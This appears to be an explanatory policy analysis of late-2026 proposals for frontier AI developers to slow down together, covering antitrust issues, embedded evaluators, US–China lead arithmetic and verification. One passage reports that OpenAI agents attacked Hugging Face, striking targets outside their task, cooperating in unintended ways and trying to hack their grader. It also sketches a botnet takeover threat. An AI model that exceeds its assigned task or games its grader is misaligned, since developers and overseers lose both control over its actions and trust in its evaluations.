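In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown for safety should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed advice from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another thought the 1978 engineers' case might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, but still preferred guidance because the agencies could easily change it. A third wanted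 the government to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

The agencies can give advice in several ways. They were already revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes. Developers could also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department would state whether it intended to challenge the plan.

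Such a letter doesn't stop customers from suing, so the remedy most of the experts preferred would not have protected the companies from the September suit. An exemption from Congress could protect them, and so could a law that set the speed limit itself, because a company that obeys a legal limit has made no agreement with its competitors.

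## Can developers slow down together while rivals are held back?

In two essays in the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei set out a plan for American developers to slow down together while the United States keeps advanced chips from China. These two aims can conflict, because a developer that slows down uses up its lead and the last part of the plan needs China's cooperation.

### A petition from inside the companies

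In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement to the US government. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

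The signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, written when the statement had 1,224 signatures. This may help explain why so many senior people signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. None of the first 20 people listed worked for xAI.

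OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, soon went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards in place. Sloan's post appeared six days before Amodei's first essay, so a leading figure at Anthropic's closest competitor had already asked for much of what Amodei proposed. That makes it harder to dismiss the slowdown as a scheme to benefit Anthropic alone.

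### What prompted Amodei's first essay

Two changes in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei that AI developers had to slow down. One was *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about then.

The other was the attack on Hugging Face by a large group of OpenAI's agents. They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. According to Amodei, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work.

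The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with the same faults could use a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack is good evidence that agents can cooperate in ways their developer didn't intend, but much weaker evidence for his timeline, which depends on how quickly agents get better at hacking.

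In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits evaluators, who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law makes some of this difficult without government support.
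3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

### Agreement within a day

Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" in response to the essay. Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards, though GPT-6 Astra was out by late October. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay "more cautiously", according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*).

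President Trump rejected the idea. He said that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former US Treasury official Connor Martin explains why the companies' agreement might not lead to a slowdown. He says Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure to keep going, and AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. AI investment could account for as much as 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a slowdown could also hurt people who own no AI shares.

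If Martin is right that assurance would be enough, the companies' situation is closer to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe between governments, and reliable inspections could make a slowdown possible. The companies' public statements can't show whether he is right, because a company that intended to rush would also say it was waiting for the others.

Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's share sale over safety concerns could cost the company money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an endorsement. But it doesn't commit OpenAI to building models more slowly.

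### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) quotes and assesses the principles for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. It also discloses serious incidents to the public.
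2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. These tests are mandatory.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer must admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

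The government could block internal training and use as well as public releases. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for these decisions, to avoid the secret and arbitrary judgements that critics feared after Fable was withdrawn. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure could prevent disputes, because the science of measuring AI risk is still too weak.

The speed limit is the most unusual of the five. If a developer finished a model on 1 March, its researchers could not use it to build a successor until at least 30 April. The company could still sell the model in the meantime, so the rule would slow research without delaying sales, whereas a government review before release does the opposite.

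Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they comply with that law. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now backs the Chip Security bill as well as MATCH and AI Overwatch.

Anthropic has taken two small steps towards slowing itself down. It promised to try a 14-day waiting period, and it delayed one *pretraining* run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks. Lifland estimates how much such measures would delay the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

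| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and the first row is based on generous assumptions: that the rule starts in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement to an AI model. In the same forecasting model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Even if the true effect is slightly larger, as Lifland thinks, Anthropic's voluntary steps are useful mainly as practice.

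### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest with embedded evaluators. In October it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information because it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

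According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic, and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, but Anthropic decides what falls within those categories.

The first large test of these terms came in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to indicate which findings depended on the missing evidence.

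The assessment covered how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which other companies would need to know before agreeing to a speed limit. Those companies have METR's judgement but can't check most of the reasons for it. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same records.

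Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. Bank supervisors get their power from government penalties, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and METR has no such penalties behind it.

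These are good reasons not to rely on METR to stop a dangerous project, but they matter less if its job is to tell competitors whether Anthropic is keeping to an agreed limit. An evaluator in that role doesn't need the power to punish Anthropic, because OpenAI could respond to a reported violation by speeding up again. It does need access that Anthropic can't quietly withdraw, and it needs to be independent, since a friendly evaluator might hesitate to report a violation.

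### How long would a lead last?

As an illustration rather than a prediction, suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, at the long end of the 2026 estimates. If the Americans halve their speed and the Chinese continue as before, the gap, measured in months of progress at today's speed, shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months. If denying the Chinese frontier technology also holds them to three quarters of their speed, the gap shrinks by only a quarter of a month every month and lasts 32 months.

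In the first case, the Americans take 16 months to make eight months' progress, so they gain eight extra months for safety work. In the second, they gain 16 extra months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so an eight-month lead is too short without denial but could be long enough with it.

The result also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying. Suppose that half of their progress comes from learning from American models, and that this half slows as much as the Americans do. If the Americans halve their speed, the Chinese slow to three quarters of theirs, even if no one withholds technology from them.

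| Chinese developers | Their speed | How long the lead lasts | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their present pace | 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Lose a quarter of their speed to denial | 0.75 | 32 months | 16 months |
| Depend on copying for half their progress | 0.75 | 32 months | 16 months |
| Depend on copying and lose another quarter to denial | 0.56 | 128 months | 64 months |
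| Agree to halve their speed too | 0.5 | It doesn't shrink | Half a month every month |

The 128-month figure is not reassuring, because when two speeds are nearly equal, a small error in either one changes the answer by years. The lead would also be less protected from copying at first, because a rival eight months behind can still learn from existing models.

A shorter lead makes the plan much harder. With the three-month gap that Raschka measured in December, American developers who halved their speed would lose their lead in six months, or in 12 if rivals were denied frontier technology. The Americans would gain at most six months for safety work, half of Amodei's minimum.

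How sharply the Americans slow down also matters. If the Chinese industry moves at full speed, an eight-month lead gives the Americans eight extra months whether they slow down slightly or stop completely. If the Chinese move at three-quarters speed, stopping completely gives the Americans just under 11 extra months, while slowing to half speed gives them 16. Holding the Chinese back therefore works better with a moderate slowdown than with a pause.

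The 60-to-90-day waiting period would use up less of a developer's lead. Lifland estimates it would delay automated AI research by about two months, a quarter of an eight-month lead. But the 3.5-to-5-month delay to automated white-collar work would be longer than a three-month lead, so Chinese developers might automate that work first if the rule did not slow them too.

All these calculations assume constant speeds, but recursive self-improvement could change those speeds. Anthropic argues that computing power will matter more as AI models do more of the research, because they need chips to run experiments and find better methods. If so, denying chips to Chinese developers would slow them more each year. But a speed limit would stop American developers from making full use of their extra chips.

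### Does denial leave China a reason to agree?

If the United States and China slowed down equally, the American lead would last indefinitely, so an agreement would be worth more to the United States than any plausible export control. People disagree about whether export controls make that agreement more or less likely.

Amodei wants to pursue talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He thinks the controls let American developers start slowing down before China agrees to anything. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China.

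The controls could also affect what China gains by agreeing. Suppose American developers lead by eight months and the controls hold Chinese developers to three-quarters of full American speed. If the Americans kept working at full speed, the Chinese would be 14 months behind after two years. If both countries agreed to work at half of full American speed, the Chinese would still be eight months behind. If only the Americans slowed to half speed, the gap would fall to two months.

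A Chinese government that cared only about its gap with the United States would prefer an agreement to a full-speed race, but would prefer a one-sided American slowdown to either. Denying China frontier technology therefore gives Beijing a reason to agree only if it expects the Americans to speed up again if it refuses. An American law that set a fixed limit regardless of what China did would remove that reason.

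Opponents of denial doubt that Beijing would see the choice this way. Amodei wrote in the September essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. China's foreign ministry responded by accusing the essay's supporters of "fearmongering" and of using a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view among American policymakers that whoever builds AGI first wins. Chinese officials who believe that Washington thinks this way have little reason to trust it to keep slowing down when victory seems close.

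Keeping the controls in place also limits what American negotiators can offer. Anthropic argues that a large lead gives the United States more influence in talks, but the controls help in bargaining only if Washington is willing to relax some of them. If it isn't, all China would get for slowing down is a slower American rival and a lower risk of disaster. That might be enough for a government that feared losing control of AI, but not for one that mainly wants to catch up.

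Lifland would instead have the United States first pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China. The United States could still threaten to speed up again during the talks, but its time to negotiate would be limited. A complete stop would use up an eight-month lead in eight months, or in less than 11 if China were denied frontier technology.

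The two sides disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and he notes that the American lead is far shorter than that. Gan's model, which borrows assumptions from Lifland's organisation, also supports a delay of several years.

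Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate how long a slowdown would need to last. If a year is enough, denying China frontier technology could create a sufficient lead without Chinese help, and losing some of Beijing's trust might be acceptable. If ten years are necessary, no realistic lead would last long enough, and damaging the chances of an agreement would be a much more serious mistake.

### What inspectors would have to check

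A waiting period is harder to check than to state. An inspector would have to establish when a developer finished a model, whether it was much more capable than the last one, and whether anybody used it to improve the next one. Someone with access to Anthropic's internal tools could check the completion date and how the model was used from the company's records. Deciding whether the model was much more capable requires judgement. It can also be unclear which uses count as improving the next model, since, as Amodei himself points out, companies have used AI models for years to write code for filtering data and for other routine research tasks.

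The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that a developer uses for AI research. An inspector could measure that use without judging how dangerous a model is. The developer and the inspector would still have to agree on which work counts as research, because the same chips also run models for customers.

Inspections among American companies look feasible if the inspectors report only whether each company is keeping to the limit. METR published its main conclusions even after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence. METR has also run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so one organisation could plausibly inspect several competitors using the same method. However, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference that evaluators' methods are still too inconsistent for easy comparison, according to EconoTimes.

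It would be much harder to check a slowdown between the United States and China. Washington would hardly let a Chinese inspector work inside Anthropic, and Beijing would have the same objection to an American at DeepSeek. Without such access, each government would have to rely on outside evidence:

- **Data centres.** Large ones are hard to hide because they need so much electricity, but an observer outside can't easily tell whether the chips are training a model or answering customers.
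- **Chips.** American officials can count licensed exports. They have less information about smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which denial encourages Chinese companies to use.
- **Released models.** Anyone can test an open-weight model, but only after its developer has finished it. Alibaba already keeps a more powerful model closed.

Denial could therefore make Chinese computing power harder to count. But a longer lead would make undetected cheating less dangerous. If China secretly worked at full speed for four months while the Americans worked at half speed, it would gain two months on them. That would cut an eight-month American lead to six months, or a three-month lead to one.

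### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, six companies had signed the White House accord, and the United States and China had agreed on their incident hotline. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may build AI.

No law required embedded evaluators or a waiting period, and no group of developers had announced a joint limit on speed. The United States and China had not agreed to slow down, and they had no agreed way to check whether the other had done so. The House version of the annual defence bill already contained the three bills on chips and chipmaking that Amodei supports, while his principles for slowing down American companies were still an outline. Congress was therefore much closer to holding China back than to making American developers use the extra time for safety.

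Anthropic's next announced step is a proposal on how governments could support the evaluators, including who should pay them and how to keep them independent. Its target date for the proposal is 15 December.
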